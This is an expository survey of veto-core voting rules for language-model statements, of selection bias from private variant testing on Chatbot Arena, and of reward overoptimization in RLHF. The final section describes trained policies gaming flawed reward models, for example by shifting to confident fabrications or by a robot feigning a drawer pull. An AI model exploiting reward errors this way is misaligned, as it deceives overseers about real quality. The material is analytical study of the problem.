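The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the proportional veto core in 1981 for finite slates. It consists of the options that no group can block, where a group's blocking power grows with its size. Chooi and colleagues extend it to an unlimited set of statements by measuring sets of statements by their probability. Let D be a distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model, and let μ(S) be the total probability of the statements in a set S. A coalition T, out of n voters, blocks statement *a* if there is a set S such that

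- every member of T prefers every statement in S to *a*, and
- μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The ε-proportional veto core contains every statement that no coalition blocks. The tolerance ε makes blocking harder.

With ε = 0, a group of 30% of voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70% of D. A group of 10% needs more than 90%. In the insult example, the 49 voters who prefer the neutral statements can block the insult, because they need more than 51% of D and the neutral statements make up 99%. Any two of these voters could also block it. The other 51 voters cannot block the neutral statements, because they need more than 49% of D and the insult makes up only 1%.

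When there are only two kinds of statement, the definition reduces to a sum. Suppose a share p of voters prefer X to Y, and X makes up a share q of D. X's supporters block Y if p + q > 1, and Y's supporters block X if p + q < 1. X's share of the model's output therefore counts as much as its share of the votes. This protects the minority from the insult, but it can also let a minority overrule a majority. If X makes up 60% of D, it wins with 41% of the votes.

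In the colour example, two voters rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. The first two voters can block blue if red and green together make up more than 60% of the samples. If all three colours are equally common, red is the only colour in the core, because blue is blocked and everyone prefers red to green. If blue makes up more than 40%, the other three voters can block red, and blue wins. After the round of training described earlier, blue made up 38%, so red would still have been the only colour in the core, although the Borda winner changed to blue.

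With infinitely many statements, the core can be empty when ε = 0. Suppose statement 1 has probability 1/2, statement 2 has 1/4, statement 3 has 1/8 and so on, and everyone prefers higher numbers. Voters can then together block each statement in favour of the next. For any positive ε, however, the core has a total probability of at least ε. To prove this, Chooi and colleagues let each voter in turn strike out their least favourite remaining statements, up to a probability of (1 − ε)/n. The statements that remain have a total probability of at least ε, and no coalition can block them.

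### Finding a statement in the core

The guarantee covers every statement the model could write, but Chooi and colleagues' algorithm needs only a sample:

1. Draw a number τ of statements from D.
2. Pick a voter at random and remove that voter's least favourite among the remaining statements.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

To see why the survivor is in the core of the sample, suppose that a coalition T of the selected voters could block it in favour of a set S. Whenever a member of T removed a statement, the survivor was still available, so that member must have liked the removed statement less. S therefore contains none of the statements T removed, which leaves at most τ − |T| − 1 statements for S, too few to block the survivor. If the sample is large enough, the sampled voters and statements represent the full population and D closely enough for the result to carry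 over.

For a probability of failure of at most δ, Chooi and colleagues set

τ = (8/ε²) · log[(32/(ε²δ)) · log(32/(ε²δ))].

The formula doesn't depend on the number of voters or possible statements. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, τ is about 10,800. If voters can only compare two statements at a time, the procedure takes about 58 million comparisons. The formula covers the worst case, but a system that needed this guarantee would have to rely on predicted preferences.

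Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can succeed with fewer samples in the worst case. Chooi and colleagues prove this using two statements and an evenly divided electorate. The core contains whichever statement the model writes slightly more often, so an algorithm has to identify that statement. This is like finding which way a nearly fair coin is biased, and it takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² samples. A similar proof, with two equally common statements and a nearly even vote, gives the same bound on the number of questions to voters. If voters answer only pairwise questions, finding a core statement on a finite slate takes a number of comparisons proportional to the number of voters times the number of statements.

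Drawing a core statement takes fewer samples than identifying one. A sample of log(1/δ)/ε statements is enough to include one with probability 1 − δ. The Habermas machine uses 16 drafts. By this formula, 16 independent drafts include a core statement with 95% probability only if ε is about 0.19 or more.

### Experiments with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on six political topics. For each test, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote one statement from the point of view of each of 100 fictional Americans, then ranked all 100 statements on behalf of each of them. Each rule picked a winner using only 20 randomly chosen voters and 20 statements. Chooi and colleagues scored each winner by its critical ε (lower is better), which is the smallest ε that puts it in the core for all 100 voters and statements.

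They also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement directly. The table gives average scores on three of the topics. The veto rule always picks from the core of the sample.

| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
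| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0050 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0093 | 0.0200 |
| Model given statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.0095 |

The veto rule's lead is unsurprising because the score measures what the rule is designed to achieve. The Schulze method did worse, but even on abortion its critical ε was only about 0.01, a tolerance of roughly 1% of voters. Plurality did worse than a random statement on all six topics.

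Statements written directly by the model scored much worse when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, their average critical ε (lower is better) was 0.28 when the model knew only the topic and 0.11 when it also had descriptions of the voters. A random statement scored 0.18 and the veto rule 0.001. Chooi and colleagues had expected the worse scores because developers tune language models to the general population.

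Each simulated voter contributed one statement, so the mix of statements matched the electorate by design. The experiments therefore don't test a generator that overrepresents some views, which is what most worries people who regard repetition as an accident.

### Generative social choice

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) avoid the question by asking the generator for the best statement for a group instead of a random one. Given a set of people and a number r, their query returns the statement that maximizes the r-th highest utility among them. If r is the size of the whole group, this is the statement that leaves the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. The answer doesn't depend on how often a model would write a statement or how many copies of it there are.

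The method uses these queries to select several statements, each representing part of the population. With 100 people and five statements, it first queries the model for the statement that maximizes the 20th-highest utility. It assigns this statement to the 20 people who like it most, sets them aside and repeats the process with the other 80. Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies balanced justified representation. Here, this means that no 20 people could all reach some level of satisfaction with another statement while all falling short of that level with their assigned statements. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including those the model never generated.

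The proof assumes that the generator answers each query perfectly, even when the query covers the whole population. If each query can cover only a small part of the population, the generator may never produce a widely liked statement, because other statements please the people in each query just as much but please hardly anyone else. Fish and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then be impossible to achieve, or require an exponential number of queries. If preferences are not too complex, however, queries about random samples of the population are enough, and the sample size need not grow with the population.

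The language model GPT-4o was poor at finding groups of people who might agree on a statement, so Fish and colleagues used a clustering algorithm for that step and had the model write statements for each group. The model's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. In a pilot on abortion policy, the system condensed the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements. Of 100 new participants, 84 said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

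When several statements are selected, a minority gets one of its own, but it cannot block a statement written for someone else. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto core to this setting, so that groups can also block sets of winners.

Similar statements can still take up several places on the final list, as often happened with the main algorithm in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a follow-up paper. The algorithm starts with a high approval threshold. A broad statement may narrowly miss it while shorter statements aimed at parts of the same group pass. By the time the threshold is low enough for the broad statement, the algorithm has already set aside many of the people who would have supported it.

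Some repetition may be appropriate. Fish and colleagues allow the same statement to appear twice, for example when 40 of 100 people share a view and five places are available. The number of copies then reflects how many people hold the view rather than how often the model writes it.

### Filling the distribution

Whoever runs the generator can take away a minority's veto by adding statements that the minority likes even less than the one it wants to block. Suppose 90 of 100 voters now prefer the insult to the neutral statements, and the other ten prefer the neutral ones. If D consists of 99 equally likely neutral statements and the insult, the ten can still block the insult, because they need to prefer more than 90% of D to it and the neutral statements make up 99%.

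Now the operator adds 11 harsher insults, which everyone likes less than the original one. The neutral statements make up 99 of 111, or about 89%, so the ten can no longer block the original insult. If the other 90 voters also prefer the harsher insults to the neutral statements, they can block every neutral statement, because they need only 10% of D and the 12 insults make up 10.8%. Only the original insult then remains in the core. If the 90 rank the harsher insults last instead, neutral statements can stay in the core alongside the original insult, and the outcome depends on how the rule chooses between them.

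No one has changed their mind about the original statements. Like green in the Borda example, the harsher insults cannot win, but they change which other option does. Under the Schulze method, the original insult wins with or without them, so the operator has only removed a protection that this method never provided.

Training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Chooi and colleagues assume a fixed D. If a developer instead used the latest policy's output as D, a response that had come to make up 98% of that output through training could defeat a single rival with the support of just over 2% of voters. Because of its past success, it would keep winning even if nearly everyone came to prefer the rival.

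### Choosing the distribution

Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the distribution broadly acceptable. They also argue that treating all options alike is itself a choice of distribution, the uniform one. A uniform distribution can work badly when there are infinitely many options. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 voters like only 0 while one likes only 1. A uniform distribution gives both numbers a probability of zero, although they are the only options anyone wants.

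One of their suggestions is to use a language model as the source, either a base model, which is trained only to predict text, or one tuned to be neutral. They cite evidence that base models are more politically moderate. Whoever chooses the model and its instructions still controls minorities' veto power.

Another way to generate candidates is to draw a random voter and have the model write from that person's point of view, as in their experiments. An operator then can't add harsher insults unless the model attributes them to voters. However, if 90 of 100 voters would write the insult, it makes up 90% of D and wins. The minority can veto the insult only if enough of the people who would vote for it would write something else.

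Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who designed the Habermas machine, have since proposed something similar in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). The original system excluded only exact repeats, but they say the candidate statements should ideally reflect the group's mix of views. Under the Schulze method, this would help a minority mainly by getting suitable statements onto the slate. Under the veto core, the proportions of different views on the slate would also determine the minority's power to block.

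Chooi and colleagues' third proposal gives each statement a probability equal to its average utility, with each voter's utilities scaled to add up to one. This makes statements that people like more harder to block and gives almost no weight to filler that everyone dislikes. If a majority ranks one statement first and that statement has more than half of the total utility, it is the only statement in the core, up to the tolerance ε. But Procaccia and colleagues proved that one cannot reliably infer average utilities from pairwise choices alone.

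*k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) also uses weights, but takes them from rankings. Each option is weighted by the number of voters who rank it among their top k. Setting k to the number of options gives Moulin's original core, in which all options count equally. Lower values of k favour the majority. With 16 options, k = 16 lets any group larger than a sixteenth of the voters exclude an option that its members all rank last. With k = 4, the group must be larger than a quarter of the voters, and k = 1 gives no such guarantee.

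Protecting minorities in this way can make the result worse for voters overall. Kizilkaya and Kempe treat voters and options as points in space, where voters prefer closer options. They divide the voters' total distance to the winner by their total distance to the best option. In the worst case, this ratio is 3 for k = 1, 9 for k = 4 and 31 for k = 16.

With k = 1, only first choices count, and the number of copies no longer matters. The neutral statements together have the weight of the voters who rank one of them first, however many statements there are. The harsher insults have no weight, because nobody ranks them first. But the minority also loses its protection. When there are only two kinds of statement, each kind's weight equals its share of the vote, so the majority always wins, and the original insult again beats the neutral statements 51 to 49.

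First-choice weights can also leave an option in the core when every voter prefers another. If one voter ranks four options C, A, B, D and another ranks them D, A, B, C, both prefer A to B, but A and B have no weight and B stays in the core. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) fixes this by adding a tiny amount to every option's weight, small enough to leave the worst-case ratio at 3. With 100 voters and 16 options, these additions can total at most about 1% of the weight, roughly one voter's share. This limit stays about the same as the number of options grows, so an operator would gain very little by adding filler.

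## Choosing the best of many noisy scores

A party with many candidates can test each one privately and publish only the one with the highest score. The published score will then tend to be too high, even if every vote is sincere and the scoring method is accurate on average for any single candidate. A measured score is the true score plus an error, and the highest measured score usually belongs to a candidate whose error was positive.

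*Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with the general form of this effect, the optimizer's curse. Statisticians also call it the winner's curse, a term also used in auction theory. The inflated estimate differs from regret, which is the loss from choosing a candidate worse than the best available. If all the scores are equally precise, the top scorer may still be the best choice, even though its score is too high.

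### The expected maximum

Suppose a developer tests N variants of a model that all have the same true score μ, and that the measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error s. The measured score of variant k is

X_k = μ + s · Z_k,

where each Z_k is a standard normal draw. The highest measured score is μ plus s times the largest of the N draws, so the average inflation is

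s · e_N,

where e_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The chance that all N draws fall below t is Φ(t)^N, where Φ(t) is the chance that a single draw does. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and therefore

e_N = ∫ t · N · φ(t) · Φ(t)^(N−1) dt,

where φ is the normal density. For two variants the integral equals 1/√π, or about 0.56. It rises to about 1.5 for 10 variants and 2.0 for 27.

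This happens even if the errors aren't normally distributed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, prove that the expected maximum of two or more independent measurements from the same distribution is higher than the expected value of one whenever the measurements vary.

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called Arena, fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and converts the result to points, with a 400-point lead corresponding to odds of ten to one. Near an even match, each vote carries a Fisher information of 1/4 about the difference in log-odds. If the opponents' strengths are known, the standard error after n votes is therefore 2/√n in log-odds, or 347.4/√n points. The table applies this formula to equally good variants.

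| Variants tested | Expected maximum, e_N | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 21.9 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24.7 | 14.3 |

A lead of 12.7 points corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons, which is small but can decide the order of closely matched models. Halving the inflation takes four times as many votes. Singh and colleagues use √(2 ln N) in place of e_N, which gives 17.7 points for 50 variants instead of 14.3. That approximation noticeably overestimates e_N when N is this small.

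### Shared errors and real differences

Variants of one model often make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ. Each error can then be split into a part that all the variants share and a part of its own:

X_k = μ + s · (√ρ · C + √(1−ρ) · Z_k).

The shared part C moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which score is highest. The average inflation therefore falls to s · √(1−ρ) · e_N. With ρ = 0.7, the best of 27 variants is inflated by about 1.1 standard errors, roughly as much as the best of four independent ones. If the errors are identical, there is no inflation.

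Variants scored on a fixed benchmark have correlated errors because they all answer the same questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) estimated the correlations in 12 families of related models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found family averages between 0.66 and 0.86. But the estimate depends on how the scores are combined and resampled. For five versions of a small Qwen2.5 model, the correlation was 0.90 when they pooled the questions from two benchmarks and 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark has 1,319 questions and the larger 14,042, so the smaller one supplied 91% of the sampling variance in the average. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions, the correlation for the average rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

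On Arena, each variant gets its own prompts and voters, so the sampling errors should be closer to independent.

Variants usually also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores are normally distributed around μ with standard deviation d. The measured scores then have standard deviation √(d² + s²), and the highest is on average √(d² + s²) · e_N above μ. On average, a share d²/(d² + s²) of this lead is real and the rest is error, so the inflation is

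s² · e_N / √(d² + s²).

With d = 20 points, 3,000 votes per variant and 27 variants, the winner's measured score is about 42 points above the average variant's. About 38 of those points are real and 4 are luck. If the variants were equally good, luck would add 12.7 points, so real differences between variants raise the published score but reduce its inflation.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

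Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million Arena comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

The public data leave out private tests, so *The Leaderboard Illusion* also uses 5,864 battles collected from the site between January and March 2025, in which the anonymous models were asked who they were. The paper attributes ten private variants to Google, seven to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterward. Meta's total rises to 43 with the variants on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second. The attributions are approximate because models can be wrong about their origin. For example, several of Arena's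 own routing models, which pass prompts on to other models, identified themselves as ChatGPT.

Singh and colleagues call private testing of many variants an unstated policy for preferred providers. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site at the time, updated those rules that May. The updated version allowed anonymous tests with private results and let providers withdraw a model, but it did not mention testing many variants in parallel.

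The operators also say that every provider had the same right to submit variants, as far as capacity allowed, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs in their sample. Even if access was equal, companies that can afford to build many variants have an advantage.

### Simulations and repeated submissions

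In Singh and colleagues' main simulation, variants have an average score of 1200, and keeping the best of 20 raises the expected score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper lists a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants, which conflicts with the main text and appendix.

In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note on an earlier version of the simulation, the operators object that the simulation's 100-point gain depended entirely on how much variation it assumed. They also distinguish choosing a better variant, which they consider part of what a benchmark is for, from choosing a lucky one. When they simulated identical models, 50 tests with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table.

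The two figures mostly measure different things. For the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above their average, the measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Voting error after 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so roughly 47 of the 50 points would reflect real differences in how much Arena's voters like the variants, and the other 3 would come from luck.

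The real part of the gain from picking the best variant can still make a comparison between companies misleading. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a company with a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger rival because it submits the best of many variants and the rival submits only one. The published score may be nearly right for the variant shown, but it is weak evidence about the company's other models.

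The top score is even less informative if the public can't use the variant that earned it. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its "experimental" Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference. They then added the downloadable version separately.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

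The operators replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. If the published ranges of about 20 points either way are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11, and a gap of 17 points is unremarkable. But with errors that large, keeping the better of two such scores would inflate the result by about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so they probably did differ in quality.

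### Training on Arena's data

A company that tests more variants also collects more of Arena's prompts, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with that data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, the models beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain did not carry over.

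LMArena objects that the result does not establish a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but this may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that such training helps on prompts like Arena's, but weaker evidence of how many points it adds when humans vote.

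This gain comes from a change in the model rather than a selection effect. Training may raise the model's true score on Arena even if its ability elsewhere doesn't improve.

### Spoilers, clones and inflated scores

Adding the spoiler D to the 21-voter profile changes the Borda winner, and so does adding the clone B′ to the 100-voter example, because B′ is so similar to B. Both results occur with complete and accurate ballots, and adding more voters with the same preferences would not change them.

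Selecting the variant with the highest score can inflate that score even if the losing variants never appear on the slate. The inflation comes from measuring each score with a limited number of votes, and it would disappear with unlimited votes.

A voting rule that is independent of clones can't correct for variants the developer has hidden, and it doesn't solve the problem even when all the variants are visible. Suppose company A enters one model, company B enters 27 identical copies of an equally good one, and a separate sample of voters judges each pair of models. By symmetry, any rule that treats the candidates alike and breaks ties at random gives each of the 28 entries the same chance of winning. Company B therefore wins 27 times in 28, or about 96% of the time, even under clone-independent rules such as the Schulze method and Ranked Pairs.

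This is consistent with the theorems about clones, because the copies are not clones in the data. Different voters judged each copy, so the copies have different recorded margins against A's model. If the same voters had ranked all 28 models and kept the copies together, the copies would have been clones, and a clone-independent rule would have given company B no advantage. The errors would then have been perfectly correlated, so the selection effect would have vanished too.

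### Publishing every score

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant it tests. Readers could then correct the winner's score for selection bias, though the score itself would be no lower. For example, if the variants are equally good, their average score has no selection bias.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for the winner's inflated score on benchmarks with public results for every task. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of the tasks, ranks the models on it, and records how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds that model's score on the full benchmark. Each sample contains fewer tasks than the benchmark, because ordinary resampling is unreliable when models are nearly tied. The average excess is then scaled down to the full number of tasks to estimate the inflation.

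They tested the correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73.

On the full benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it was 0.9 points for the two tied leaders, and correcting for it lowered their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. These corrections cover only selection among the published models, so they miss the further inflation that a company adds by hiding its weaker variants.

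Other methods produce valid confidence intervals for a selected winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) allows any dependence between the candidates. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a controlled amount of randomness to the selection and lists leaderboards as one application.

When the losing scores are hidden, Yang and Chen calculate how many private variants a company could have tested before its published lead stopped being statistically convincing. The number depends on the minimum correlation they assume between the variants. Often, though, a lead is too small to be convincing even if nobody tested any private variants. This was true of 391 of the 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

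### Limits and fresh votes

Singh and colleagues also propose a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per provider. With equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, testing three instead of 27 would cut the inflation from 12.7 points to 5.4. But a provider could still choose the best of 27 by testing three variants in each of nine rounds, because the proposal limits only simultaneous tests.

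The most direct remedy is to score the winner again on new votes that were not used to choose it. The new score has no selection bias, no matter how many variants the company tested or how their errors were correlated. Combining the old and new votes reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the winner's score was inflated by 12.7 points after 3,000 votes, then adding 2,000 new votes would still leave the combined score about 7.6 points too high on average. A score based on the new votes alone would avoid this bias, but its standard error would be 7.8 points.

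In their reply, the operators promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, they would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader version from September 2025. Any model tested anonymously before release now has a "preliminary" score until it has enough fresh votes.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, does not specify how many votes are enough or require Arena to discard the earlier votes. In July 2026, Arena counted only votes from 1 July onwards in Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, without giving a reason in the changelog.

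Arena's policy explicitly allows every provider to test multiple variants, sets no limit on how many, and keeps the results private. But it does address the mismatch between tested and released models that arose with Llama 4. To get a score for a model that is available early on Arena, a provider must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score. Otherwise, a company could withdraw a winner that did poorly on a retest and submit the runner-up, which would be selecting again.

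Collecting new votes does not remove an advantage that a model gained by training on Arena's data, because new users often ask the same things as earlier ones. In Singh and colleagues' sample, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January.

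## What optimization does to an estimate of collective preference

A company that submits the best of 27 variants has at least tested all 27. Training searches a far larger set of responses for high learned scores, and people have judged almost none of those responses. Overoptimization begins when raising the learned score further lowers the quality it is meant to measure. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes this as an extreme case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people optimize for it.

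Learned scores go wrong for several reasons. If there are too few comparisons, each score is partly due to chance, and more comparisons of the same kind will correct this. Scores for responses unlike any that people have compared are extrapolated, and they improve only if people judge responses of that sort. When people disagree, a single score can also misstate what they want on average, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

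### A rare response with a high score

Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways. A plain answer has a quality of 0, a helpful answer 1, and a confident fabrication −2. The starting model writes them 50%, 49.9% and 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores plain and helpful answers correctly, but it gives fabrications a 4 because they are detailed and fluent, like the answers that annotators preferred.

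This score looks excellent on the starting model's own samples. Its correlation with quality is 0.93, and it ranks two samples of different kinds correctly 99.6% of the time. Annotators who compare 300 random pairs have a 55% chance of never seeing a fabrication.

The table applies the exact solution for the trained policy to this example.

| Weight of the KL penalty, λ | Fabrications | Average score | Average quality | KL divergence |
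|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.18 | −0.32 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 3.99 | −1.99 | 6.9 |

Light training improves the policy by replacing plain answers with helpful ones. Heavier training makes it produce fabrications while the average score keeps rising. The same happens with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Average quality falls from 0.97 with N = 10 to −0.90 with N = 1,000, where the samples are likely to include at least one fabrication.

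### Scaling laws

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large, fixed reward model in place of people. Its "gold" score defined quality, and its choices were used to train smaller reward models. As they optimized against a smaller model, the gold score first rose in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and later fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gain was close to a·d − b·d², which peaks at d = a/(2b). Rafailov and colleagues found a similar curve in 2024 for methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

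Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their model, the qualities of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in average quality over the starting policy is at most

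σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so no policy can do better than choose the best of the suitable responses they cover. The expected maximum of normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, as it did for the variants on a leaderboard. For the limit from K, an entropy inequality implies that t times the gain is at most K + t²σ²/2 for every t > 0, and setting t = √(2K)/σ shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K).

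A policy can come within a constant factor of this bound if developers take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair once, and favour those that win most often. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization without raising the limit on the gain. More data help slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

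The theorem explains why gains stop but not why quality falls. In the construction that nearly attains the bound, each response's score equals its expected quality given the data, so pursuing a higher score never lowers expected quality. Quality falls only if scores are systematically wrong, like the score of 4 for fabrications.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its choices in comparisons covering 1,000 prompts from Arena. For each trained model, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the amount of optimization that produced the highest gold score. Across ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimization method, a straight line in √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. Lines in √M or M fitted much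 worse.

For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as √log M, so the experiment only weakly supports the exact form there. The peaks are better than a developer could expect to reach, because the experimenters located them with the gold score, which developers cannot see. Both optimization methods selected or reweighted samples from the starting model instead of training a new policy. One model supplied all the choices, so the experiment does not include disagreement between people.

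### Accurate on held-out comparisons, wrong during search

Developers commonly check a reward model on comparisons left out of its training. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows how little this check can reveal. Its simulated robots start from a policy that imitates demonstrations. At each step, a planner draws 256 variations on that policy's plan, scores them with a reward model fitted to pairwise choices, and executes an average of the variations, weighted towards those with the highest scores.

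In one task, the robot has to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips without knowing which had the higher true score. The resulting reward model agreed with 97% of held-out choices, the highest rate in the study. The imitating policy opened the drawer in all ten runs. With hard search against this reward model, the robot failed in all 20 runs, pulling in front of the handle without touching it.

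The labeller had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by their true scores, or dropped 55 pairs at random, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. When they dropped the 55 close pairs and ordered the rest correctly, hard search never opened it. The planner chooses among similar plans, so it depends on the order of close pairs. The held-out choices tested only clearer pairs.

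Another reward model, trained on 500 simulated labels, agreed with 88% of held-out choices, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true scores. Hard search is not always harmful. In a task with a sliding window, it did better than not searching at every number of labels tested.

The experiments used small networks and simulated robots, and most results rest on 10 or 20 runs. But they separate the reward model's errors from other problems, because the planner used the true physics and a perfect score was available for comparison. The results suggest that it is useful to test a reward model on the responses that optimization favours.

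### Ensembles and new comparisons

One defence is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), found that ensembles don't eliminate the problem, because all the members can make the same mistake. If every reward model gives fabrications a 4, for example, there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

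Bakshi and Bose found both outcomes. They trained five reward models and used the average score minus one standard deviation. With 500 simulated labels, optimizing this score opened the drawer in all ten runs, compared with 11 of 20 for a single reward model. With the human labels, it succeeded in only one run of ten. The disagreement between the five models understated their true error by a factor of up to 2.8, because all five learned from the same labels.

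Collecting comparisons on trajectories the planner had chosen worked better. When 250 of the 500 labels came from these trajectories, the average true score under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the cautious ensemble raised it to 975, above the imitating policy's 898. The equivalent in RLHF is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses. This corrects extrapolation errors, but it also changes the comparison distribution, which alone changed the winner from red to blue in the colour example.

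### When a KL penalty is too weak

A KL constraint does not stop a policy from exploiting some errors, because the policy can do so while staying close to the starting model. For example, a policy might usually behave like the starting model but, with probability w, pick from the highest-scoring share q of responses. Its KL divergence from the starting model is then at most w · log(1/q).

Suppose the scores are pure error, and a share 1/t² of responses scores above t for every t of at least 1. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. With w = 0.001 and t = 1,000,000, the policy's average score rises by about 2,000 with a KL divergence of less than 0.03, but its quality does not improve. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average score by at most about 0.24.

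Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call this failure catastrophic Goodhart in their 2024 paper of that name. They prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with no more utility than the starting model, despite a KL penalty. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty raises utility. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so the result is more a warning about other reward signals than an explanation of the declines Gao and colleagues measured.

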